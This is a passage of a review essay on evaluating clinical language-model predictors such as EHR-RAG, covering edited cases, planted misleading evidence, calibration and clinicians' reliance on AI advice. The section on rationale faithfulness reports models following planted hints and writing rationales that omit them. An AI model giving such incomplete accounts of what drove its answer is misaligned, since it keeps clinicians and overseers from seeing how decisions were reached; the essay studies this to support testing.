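The task was sometimes unfair, because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and some options may be impossible to make correct with a small edit. For the bowel patient, the target was a finding that isn't specific to his disease, so the model would have had to give him a different disease. GPT-4o mini judged plausibility in 837 of the attempts, including its own, and MedGemma judged the other 63. No clinician checked any of them. The model that made the edit also answered the new question, so a good edit followed by a wrong answer counted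 as a failure.

The low success rate is still a concern for systems that depend on such edits, such as the case-editing method of You et al. If an edit doesn't change what it should, the system's estimate of how much the finding matters will be wrong.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also put a line such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question. They report that the answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. This is weak evidence of bias. The added line gave a fixed age for many questions, so it could contradict the case. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old white male and then described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The models' answers could also vary between runs, and the rates listed for the six models average 36%, which doesn't match the overall 20.3%.

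### False, misleading and reordered evidence

In the tests described so far, the altered fact is true of the imagined patient, so the model's prediction should reflect it. But real records also contain errors, so a good reasoner should sometimes doubt them. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about whether a treatment works, each with the clinical trials that answer it. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object or a poison. The altered evidence might describe patients doing better on heroin, or a trial of a SIM card.

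Nine models mostly answered as if the trials were real. They chose "uncertain" more often without the trials, so they could partly detect that the treatment was implausible, but supplying the trials largely removed this effect. Telling the models to be skeptical helped only slightly. Even with that instruction, swapping in a false treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Showing two of the models a warning from a separate error detector, or their own earlier answer given without the trials, also made little difference.

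The models' answers are partly excusable because they were asked what the studies showed, and a faithful summary of an absurd study is itself absurd. Mo and colleagues accept that nobody has settled when a model should doubt a source instead of summarizing it faithfully. But clinical prediction systems give the same kind of instruction when they tell a model to base its answer on the record. If a wrong diagnosis code gets into EHR-RAG's evidence, a general reminder to consider the other side probably won't stop the judge from relying on it.

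Misleading evidence can be harmful even when it is true. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), Feng, Lu and colleagues turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. The model being tested receives one finding at a time and either waits or commits to one of ten diagnoses. Three other language models marked the point where the findings ruled out every diagnosis except the right one, and the test included only cases on which all three agreed.

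In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues added a weak or a strong clue to a wrong diagnosis. The strong clue reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak one. Some shift is reasonable, because a real clue should affect the diagnosis. But strong clues also shifted models toward the wrong diagnosis even after earlier findings had excluded it.

Shuffling the findings that came before the decisive point also changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Timing explains part of this, since a model that commits after five findings has received different facts in the two orders. But outcomes also differed when the model committed only after receiving the same facts in both orders, even though its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were then almost identical. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the same facts should not change the result, so this is a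 clear error and a good reason to test EHR-RAG with its two arguments swapped.

The models committed to an answer too early more often when they wrote out extended reasoning before each decision. The seven models tested this way did so in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 59.2% to 13.9%.

Feng and colleagues had more success with a program that controls when the model may answer. It supplies a reference collection of findings that distinguish easily confused diseases, compiled from other case reports. In a separate call, the model then reviews each proposed diagnosis and must quote supporting passages, which the program checks word for word against the record. With Qwen3.8-27B, shuffling the evidence changed 1.8% of diagnoses instead of 37.4%, and strong misleading clues led to the planted diagnosis in 11.0% of cases instead of 54.4%.

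Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points across five models. The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.8, came mainly from getting the model to answer, because on its own it left 59.8% of cases unanswered. In an ablation on 200 cases, removing the reference collection lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0. Removing the collection had the larger effect for four of the five models. This fits the conclusion from probability theory that correcting the weight of a finding requires outside information.

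### Real notes and artificial ones

Nearly all of these cases are short and contain only details that someone has selected. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) show how much this selection matters. They took 1,001 intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital, removed everything written after admission, and changed one vital sign or demographic fact at a time. They made the same changes in a template that listed only vital signs and demographic facts. Eight models then predicted death in hospital and length of stay in intensive care.

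The table gives the averages for changes to vital signs. A response has the correct direction if, for example, the predicted risk of death rises when the heart rate goes from 89 to 120.

| Prediction | Text | Correct direction | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Real note | 67.1% | 4.4% |
| Death | Template | 87.9% | 21.9% |
| Length of stay | Real note | 65.2% | 3.4% |
| Length of stay | Template | 81.0% | 29.0% |

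The models usually responded in the right direction in the template, but did so only about two thirds of the time in the real notes, where chance would give half. Their answers there also rarely changed. A good result on a short artificial case may therefore be weak evidence that a model will use the same fact in a full record.

A small response to an edit isn't always wrong, since a real note contains plenty of other evidence and one abnormal reading should rarely overturn a prediction. An edit can also make the note contradict itself, as when the heart rate is changed to 120 but the doctor's text still describes a stable patient. The severity scale is also crude, counting a systolic blood pressure of 125 as worse than one of 92, which few intensive-care doctors would accept. Even on real notes, the models chose the right one of four equally common lengths of stay only 29% of the time, compared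 with 25% by chance.

Changing a patient's gender or ethnicity had smaller average effects but still altered up to 23% of some models' answers. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white and Asian patients. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues link these differences to known disparities in care. A model could score better on past records by reproducing such disparities.

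Artificial cases also leave out the hospital routines that produce many shortcuts. The DDXPlus patients have no 4 am blood tests, routine discharge-planning entries or billing codes, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model relies on such data. Half of the cases in MedEinst are traps by design, so a hospital can't use GPT-5's trap rate to estimate how often the model would make this error on its wards.

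A direct test of EHR-RAG would use the real records in EHRSHOT. Researchers could move routine blood tests to other hours or delete discharge-planning entries, then compare how often the predictions change with and without the dual path. They would also need to run each unaltered record several times to measure how often predictions change when nothing has been edited.

### Training on altered notes

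Altered cases can also serve as training data. Doctors have their own writing styles and see different kinds of patients, so a model can learn to predict a diagnosis partly from who wrote the note. To counter this, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, used a language model to rewrite notes as another caregiver might have written them, keeping the diagnosis the same, and trained models on both the original and rewritten notes. This weakened the link between style and diagnosis in the training data, and the models did better on notes from settings they hadn't seen.

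Unlike asking for two arguments, which changes only the prompt, training on altered cases changes the model, so it can change the weight the model gives to a finding. For example, training a model on copies of each record with the blood test at different hours and the outcome unchanged would push the likelihood ratio it gives to a 4 am test toward 1.

*MediEval* (2026) applies the idea to newer language models. It describes a benchmark of true and false medical statements set in real patients' records, and a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with a heavier penalty for dangerous confusions. This training raised Macro-F1 by 16.4 points over the same model without it and eliminated a type of error that the paper calls "truth inversion". Judging statements is a different task from predicting a heart attack, so the gain may not carry over.

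Unlike prompting, this kind of training requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, and the hospital has to know which shortcut to target before anyone can write the altered copies. Training may also make the model less accurate on the hospital's own patients if the hour of a blood test carries real information there. The asthma pattern would be even harder to remove. Rewriting the notes of pneumonia patients so that asthma appears at random would train the model to treat asthma as irrelevant to survival, which would still hide asthma patients' need for intensive care.

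## Whether rationales and stated confidence can be trusted

A clinician who receives a prediction has the answer, the rationale and perhaps a stated confidence level, but rarely has time to alter the case and run the model again. They can check whether the cited facts are in the record and support the conclusion, but they can't tell from the rationale whether those facts led to the answer. If the hour of a blood test made the model predict a long stay, it could still write a plausible rationale about ventilators and smoking.

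Many researchers treat a rationale as a record of how the model decided. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 on step-by-step reasoning. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the written reasoning reflecting what the model computed.

### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

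Barez and colleagues say that the answer must depend on the steps in a faithful rationale, and that the rationale must disclose every factor critical to the answer. They also want the reasoning to be sound, although they accept that a model can report bad reasoning accurately. For a clinician worried about shortcuts, full disclosure matters most, because a rationale can be true in every line and still omit the shortcut.

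Planting a hint directly tests whether a model's rationale is complete. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial models 100 questions from US medical licensing exams and added a line naming one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it.

| Model | Chose the wrong hinted option | Fall in accuracy | Rationales that mentioned the hint |
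|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Following the hint is partly excusable, since a student who read "the correct answer is option B" on an exam paper might also choose B. The bigger problem is that GPT-5 and Gemini then produced medical rationales for B that left out the hint. Claude's rationales were more open about the hint, but Claude followed it about as often, so disclosure helps only if someone reads the rationale and acts on it.

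Results outside medicine are similar. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a 2023 study, researchers biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by always putting the right option in the same place in the examples. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues tested a similar bias on the newer models and found almost no effect, so at least that weakness seems to have shrunk.

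*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that a rationale is unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. The paper separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that reaches the answer directly. For example, a hint might lead a model to emphasize different symptoms, which then change its answer. The reasoning would then have helped produce the answer without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to dismissing such rationales as irrelevant to the answer, but a clinician reading one would still not learn that a hint had influenced it.

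Deleting the cited evidence tests whether the answer depends on it. Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, then blanked out one quoted passage at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They think this is probably because the rationales were written to fit an answer. Another possible explanation is that exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so losing one shouldn't change a good answer.

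They also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but their accuracy figures contradict this. For GPT-5, the share of removals that corrected a wrong answer was 28 points higher than the share that spoiled a right one. But GPT-5 had answered only 8 questions wrongly and 92 correctly, so the first share covers far fewer cases, and overall accuracy fell by two points.

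Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, obtained a better result by deleting more evidence at once. Their system, also called TRIAGE, is a small open model trained to write a separate case for each outcome before giving a risk. For 1,000 intensive-care patients, they erased the measurements cited in selected sentences of the rationale for the predicted outcome, then ran the model again. The predictions changed more and more as cited measurements were erased, but hardly changed when the same number were erased at random. When all the cited measurements were erased, agreement with the original predictions fell below chance. That makes sense if the predictions depend on the evidence, because most of what remained would favor the other outcome.

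The rationales also changed appropriately when Jang and colleagues erased the evidence for half of the sentences. Those sentences mostly disappeared from the new rationale, and the others mostly stayed. So the cited findings probably influenced the model. But the rationales could still be incomplete. If the model also used how often nurses took measurements, every rationale could omit this and the model would still pass the test.

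Testers can also cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after ten, the last nine probably didn't determine the answer, though they may still have been useful as a check. One sentence may be enough in an easy case, so this test is most informative when the evidence conflicts.

### The advocates and the judge

In EHR-RAG, two advocates each argue for an assigned outcome before the judge chooses a label, so their arguments can't explain how the system reached its answer. A clinician can still use each argument as a list of findings to check against the record.

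Only the judge's rationale is meant to explain the label, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether it does. One reason for doubt is the default rule that the judge answers no in balanced cases. If that rule decided a case, a rationale that listed the strengths of the short-stay argument instead of citing the rule would be misleading, even if every item were true. The extra instruction to lean toward yes on heart attacks works much like a planted hint.

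*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness by changing the input, but notes that nobody has yet extended Afolabi and colleagues' deletion test to free-text answers or long-term records. A workable version of this test for EHR-RAG could reuse the existing searches and arguments and change only what the judge reads.

Testers would first run the judge about ten times on each unaltered case, because GPT-5's answers can vary. They would then swap the order of the two arguments without changing their wording. The label and main reasons should change no more than they did across the unaltered runs. According to Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, language models that judge texts can favor one because of where it appears, because it is longer or because they wrote it, and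 randomizing the order is a standard precaution.

Accuracy alone could hide this problem. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer without written reasoning on 15 medical datasets, and reordered the answer options. For the 11 models reported in most detail, reordering changed between 4.5% and 16.6% of answers. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

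Next, the testers would remove the finding the judge's rationale relies on most. They would have to delete it from both arguments and from the pooled evidence, or the judge would still see it. As a control, they would remove a finding of similar length that the rationale doesn't mention. They would then remove the losing side's strongest finding, which should make the original label more secure. Above all, they would record whether the label and the reasons change together.

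| Label after removing the winning side's main finding | Reasons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Drop the finding and favor the other side | The finding mattered, as the rationale implied |
| Changes | Barely change | The reasons do not explain the label |
| Stays the same | Drop the finding and rely on others | The other evidence was enough, or the judge was fitting reasons to a fixed answer |
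| Stays the same | Still cite the finding | The judge is not checking its reasons against the record |

The third result is ambiguous, but repeated runs would help. Suppose the judge predicted a short stay for the aneurysm patient in nine runs out of ten, but in only six after the testers removed her quick return to consciousness. That detail probably mattered, even though the majority answer stayed the same. If the judge still predicted a short stay every time after the testers removed every sign of recovery, the prediction probably came from the default rule or something unmentioned. The testers could reverse the default rule to help settle which, then count how many of the changed answers came with a rationale that mentioned the rule.

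For 300 patients, running five versions of each case ten times would require 15,000 calls to the judge. A research group could afford that, and so, certainly, could a company that wants to sell such a system to hospitals.

### Measuring calibration

A model can give faithful rationales but badly calibrated confidence, or the reverse, so confidence needs separate measures. The usual measures are expected calibration error and the Brier score, and lower is better for both.

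Suppose that ten patients form two groups of five. Three patients in the first group and one in the second stay in hospital for at least a week. Three models predict these risks:

| Model | Risk for each of the first five | Risk for each of the other five | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |

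To find the calibration error, a researcher puts patients with similar predicted risks together and compares the average prediction with the share who had the outcome:

calibration error = Σ (group size / all patients) × |share with the outcome − average prediction|

Model A predicted 90% for a group in which 60% stayed long, a gap of 0.3. For the other group the gap was 0.1, so the error is 0.2. The Brier score works patient by patient:

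Brier score = average of (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a long stay and 0 for a short one. When model A predicts a 90% chance of a long stay, the patient adds 0.01 to the sum if the stay is long and 0.81 if it is short, so confident errors raise the sum sharply.

Model B is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every patient the same risk. Model A ranks the patients exactly as well as model C, but its overconfidence gives it a slightly worse Brier score than model B. Calibration error also depends on how the predictions are grouped, as Ye and colleagues warn. If a researcher put all ten of model A's predictions in one group, the calibration error would fall from 0.20 to 0.10.

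### Confidence on exams and with patients

On exam questions, the better language models are now fairly well calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 2,000 medical questions each, then asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average calibration error of 0.060, GPT-5 had 0.063 and the older GPT-4o had 0.127. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate but had an error of 0.094, because it was overconfident. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for dermatology to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance probably accounts for some of that range.

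Stated confidence can have a small average error and still be little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o gave a confidence of 8 or more for 165 of its 166 correct answers and for 67 of its 71 wrong ones. A score that high therefore raised the probability that GPT-4o was right from 70% to 71%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05.

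Cao and colleagues' account of the aneurysm patient ends with "Confidence: High", and they describe the system's predictions as "more calibrated". But they didn't measure calibration, and a single correct prediction can't show it. The label would be informative if the judge gave it to wrong predictions much less often than to correct ones, but they don't report how often it gave the label to wrong predictions. According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that use language models to predict clinical risk pay little attention to calibration.

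A model can be well calibrated on exam questions but poorly calibrated on patients. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical decision model with calibration errors of 0.028 to 0.063 on three sets of knowledge questions. When the same model predicted deaths in hospital, its calibration error was 0.286, and its average predicted risk was 31.2%, although only 2.6% of patients died. The model may have learned the answer to an exam question, but whether a patient dies depends on events that haven't happened yet and on how often such patients die at that hospital.

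Jang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 are more mixed. In a set of intensive-care patients, 14.2% of whom died, the model's stated risks of death had a Brier score of 0.103, somewhat better than the 0.122 from predicting 14.2% for every patient. For sepsis, which 4.0% of patients developed, GPT-5.1 scored 0.084, worse than the roughly 0.039 from predicting 4.0% for everyone.

Badly calibrated risks may still help decide which cases to pass to a person. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that such risks often distinguish more reliable predictions from less reliable ones, mainly on tasks where the model already does well. This modest use requires a number, so it isn't possible with a judge that returns only a label, or "High" nearly every time.

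### Whether considering both sides improves confidence

Jang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question. They had two open models predict deaths among 3,228 intensive-care patients, and calculated each patient's risk from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. When the models answered immediately, their confidence ranged from 50% to nearly 100%. When gpt-oss-120b wrote a rationale first, its confidence was at least 99.98% for every patient.

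The rationale itself was part of the problem. In 71.7% of cases, gpt-oss-120b ended it with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die. The model was then almost certain to give the matching answer, so the probability mostly measured whether the answer would match the verdict. The rationales also tended to cite evidence for one side only.

Jang and colleagues then told the models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding. To get a graded risk, they ran each model ten times per patient and counted how often it predicted death.

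| Model | Instruction | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Ordinary | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.760 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Weigh both sides | 0.205 | 0.185 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-14B | Ordinary | 0.583 | 0.519 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-14B | Weigh both sides | 0.575 | 0.507 | 0.708 |

Weighing both sides improved both models' calibration only slightly. About 13% of patients in the full dataset died, so predicting 13% for everyone would score about 0.115, far better than either model did.

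Training helped much more. Jang and colleagues first trained a smaller model to argue for each possible outcome and then answer, without giving a verdict in between. After this stage, the model's average calibration error across five datasets was 0.180. A second stage, which directly adjusted the model's probabilities to fit patients' outcomes, reduced the error to 0.038. Two-sided rationales may have made that training more effective, but the large gain came from comparing predictions with patients' actual outcomes, which EHR-RAG does not do.

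The same experiments show that one-sided rationales can be worse than none. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.864 for models trained to answer without reasons, 0.838 for those trained on one-sided rationales, and 0.869 for those trained on two-sided rationales. The gain from two-sided rationales is too small to show that they improve the ranking of patients, but they do seem to avoid the drop.

Considering alternatives can also help when the model rates each one separately. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, noticed that a model may give 60% confidence both to a claim that an actor was born in 1980 and to a claim that he was born in 1990. They have the model generate rival answers and rate each without seeing the others, then divide its confidence in the original answer by its total confidence across all the answers, including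 the original. If a model gave 80% to a long stay and 60% to a short one, the corrected risk of a long stay would be 80/140, or 57%. Combined with a measure of how often repeated answers agreed, the method had lower calibration error than the best alternative on two sets of general-knowledge questions, by an average of 0.077 and 0.092.

In medicine, Du and colleagues found that rating each answer option separately helped one model and harmed another. One version of Jev, a commercial model, gave a probability of 100% to 1,819 answers when it rated all the options together, and 102 of those answers were wrong. Rating each option separately removed these false certainties and raised accuracy among Jev's most confident 5% of answers from about 95% to over 99%. With D3-27B, an open model, the same change lowered accuracy among the most confident 20% from 97.9% to 91.5%. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR)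 Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024), an older paper, reports that some methods of choosing among several candidate answers made calibration worse.

Arguing an assigned side seems to make language models overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between ten models and asked each debater privately for its chance of winning. The average rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a confidence of at least 75%, although only one could win. Even when each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance was exactly 50%, average confidence rose to 57%.

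These were policy debates, and a debater can expect to win without believing that its side is true. EHR-RAG's advocates also never read each other's arguments and aren't asked for a probability. Still, the results are a good reason not to ask for one. The judge hasn't argued a side, but it is the same model as the advocates and may trust text that it wrote itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence.

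A sensible change to EHR-RAG would be to ask the model for a risk estimate after both arguments but before any verdict, in a fresh conversation that doesn't present the arguments as the model's own. Another option is to count how often repeated runs agree, but this isn't safe by itself. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that leading models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this measure on problems they often got wrong.

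The hospital would then have to recalibrate the number on its own patients, whatever method produced it, much as model A's 90% and 10% became model C's 60% and 20%. *MedJev* warns that a correction fitted to one benchmark doesn't reliably improve the probabilities on another, so the hospital would probably need a separate correction for each outcome. Fitting each correction would require data on past patients with known outcomes, which the hospital could also use to train a conventional model.

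## Clinicians given confident, reasoned advice

Even a recalibrated prediction with an honest rationale will sometimes be wrong, and the patient then depends on a clinician to notice. Most of the evidence on how well clinicians notice such errors comes from experiments with advice that gives reasons for a single answer, which is what a language model normally produces. In these experiments the advice concerned diagnosis and treatment, so clinicians could check it against their medical knowledge, which is harder to do with a forecast of a long hospital stay or a heart attack.

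### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

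Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the leading diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, then on the patients affected by the errors, the reasoning score fell by about 23 points and the leading diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

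This result is especially relevant to counterfactual evidence because of how the trial was scored. Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered it as *Trust or Verify?* and planned for physicians to name up to three diagnoses for each patient and list the findings for and against each one. So everyone in the trial had to write down opposing evidence, and the planted errors still did a lot of damage. The exercise clearly wasn't enough to prevent that, but it may have helped, since both groups did it and the damage might have been worse without it.

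The trial also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because both groups had ChatGPT. Other research suggests it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below baseline. The trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped either, because every participant had completed it.

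### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a system made on its own. The system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for up to three rounds, much as EHR-RAG searches a patient's record. It then answers and cites the passages it used. Llama-4 Scout, an open model, wrote the answers.

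The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer unaided, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and rated whether each cited passage supported it. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. The physicians could then keep or change their own answer.

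The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

An average gain can hide a lot of over-reliance, so Chanda and colleagues also used two measures of how physicians responded to the advice:

relative AI reliance = answers changed to CORA's / cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right

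relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong

A physician who always followed CORA would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. The ideal is 100% on both. The physicians scored 64.3% (110 of 171) on AI reliance and 64.6% (31 of 48) on self-reliance, so they didn't follow CORA blindly, but they weren't very good at telling right advice from wrong. The results varied greatly with whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

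| Situation | Citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were good at resisting wrong answers whose citations looked irrelevant, but they gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians did not reliably notice when a passage fell short in this way.

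A supportive citation was weak evidence that CORA's answer was right. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions. The published percentages imply that the majority saw support for 143 of CORA's 168 correct answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones, which gives support a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favor of the answer being right. A lack of support has a ratio of about 0.27, so it is more useful as a warning.

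Giving up a correct answer wasn't necessarily unreasonable, though. When exactly one of the two was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. A physician who knew this would have done best on average by switching every time. CORA was right in 87.5% of all cases, while physicians using it were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a similar gap in an earlier randomized trial, where access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning although GPT-4 did well alone. A safeguard would therefore have to make clinicians more suspicious of wrong answers in particular, because making them more suspicious in general could lower their accuracy.

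Chanda and colleagues did not assign citation support at random, and physicians rated it after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were correct at first but unsure might have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change their answer. Their doubt would then explain part of the difference between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25. The groups are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for 8 of 23 (34.8%) runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. But there is some evidence that citations themselves can make people trust an answer more. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised lay readers' trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

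The physicians also answered each question twice, and no comparison group reconsidered without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question. Reconsidering can also do harm. Six of the 23 changes from right to wrong happened when CORA had also given the right answer. These changes could be slips, or a cited passage may have raised needless doubt.

### What a written explanation adds

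Before language models became common, researchers tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI predictions. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians saw AI predictions for written cases. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that systematically biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly protect against them. Written explanations might have been expected to do better, because clinicians can compare a stated reason with the facts of the case.

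*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese university. To choose the best medication in each of 15 exam cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five options, both before and after seeing GPT-4o's advice. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, and the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without it. The researchers randomly assigned students to advice with or without an explanation so, unlike in the CORA study, any difference between the groups should come from the explanation.

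An explanation raised the probability that students gave to the correct option by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. GPT-4o was usually right, so the explanations helped by 3.3 points on average. They also made students more certain of their answers when the advice was wrong. Khanna and colleagues think this happens because a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers take a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

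To estimate how much students trusted the advice, the researchers asked what accuracy would justify each change of mind under Bayes' rule. Suppose a student raises the probability of a drug from 30% to 85% after GPT-4o recommends it. The odds go from 0.43 to 5.67, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 13. If an adviser is right with probability μ and its errors fall evenly on the other four options, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of:

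μ / ((1 − μ)/4) = 4μ / (1 − μ)

This equals 13 when μ is about 77%, so the student treats GPT-4o as slightly more accurate than it is. (Khanna and colleagues give 85% for this example, but their formula gives 77%.) On average, students who were given explanations updated as if GPT-4o were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong.

The explanations raised the implied accuracy by only 4.3 points, so they account for only part of this excess trust. Some of the excess may also have been justified, because an explanation can remind a student of a real fact, such as the recommended limit for a blood fat. A student who then recognizes the right drug should be more confident than the adviser's average accuracy warrants. The 4.9-point loss when the advice was wrong is clearer evidence of harm.

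Stating uncertainty did not help. Some students saw GPT-4o's two leading options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When this advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when GPT-4o named a single drug. In the researchers' example, the explanation discusses the merits of both drugs but recommends one, so mentioning an alternative may not make readers more careful.

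In an exploratory analysis, students who did well on the questions but were suitably unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. At GPT-4o's accuracy, that works out to a net loss of about 0.7 points. Students who did badly but felt certain benefited most. If this pattern holds, explanations would be least useful to careful people, which is worrying. But the participants were students answering exam questions, and more experienced readers may respond differently.

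An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, compared how people with different levels of training judged images of skin lesions with help from an AI system. The nearly 800 participants included primary care physicians. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a written explanation or images of similar conditions. For lay people, explanations raised accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). A wrong prediction without an explanation lowered accuracy by 14.6%.

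The physicians' accuracy, by contrast, held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. They also benefited from the AI without explanations. DHInsights reports that their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could be valuable if it leads them to order a test or ask a colleague when they are unsure.

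Primary care physicians resisted bad explanations of skin lesions, but physicians working in dermatology gave up correct answers in the CORA study. This may be because a physician can check claims about an image against the image itself. A guideline passage carries outside authority, and the physician can't easily tell whether another passage contradicts it. EHR-RAG's arguments resemble both kinds of advice. They cite facts that a clinician could look up in the patient's record, but they also make general claims, for example about how long patients usually stay in intensive care after aneurysm surgery.

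### Experience, and who answers first

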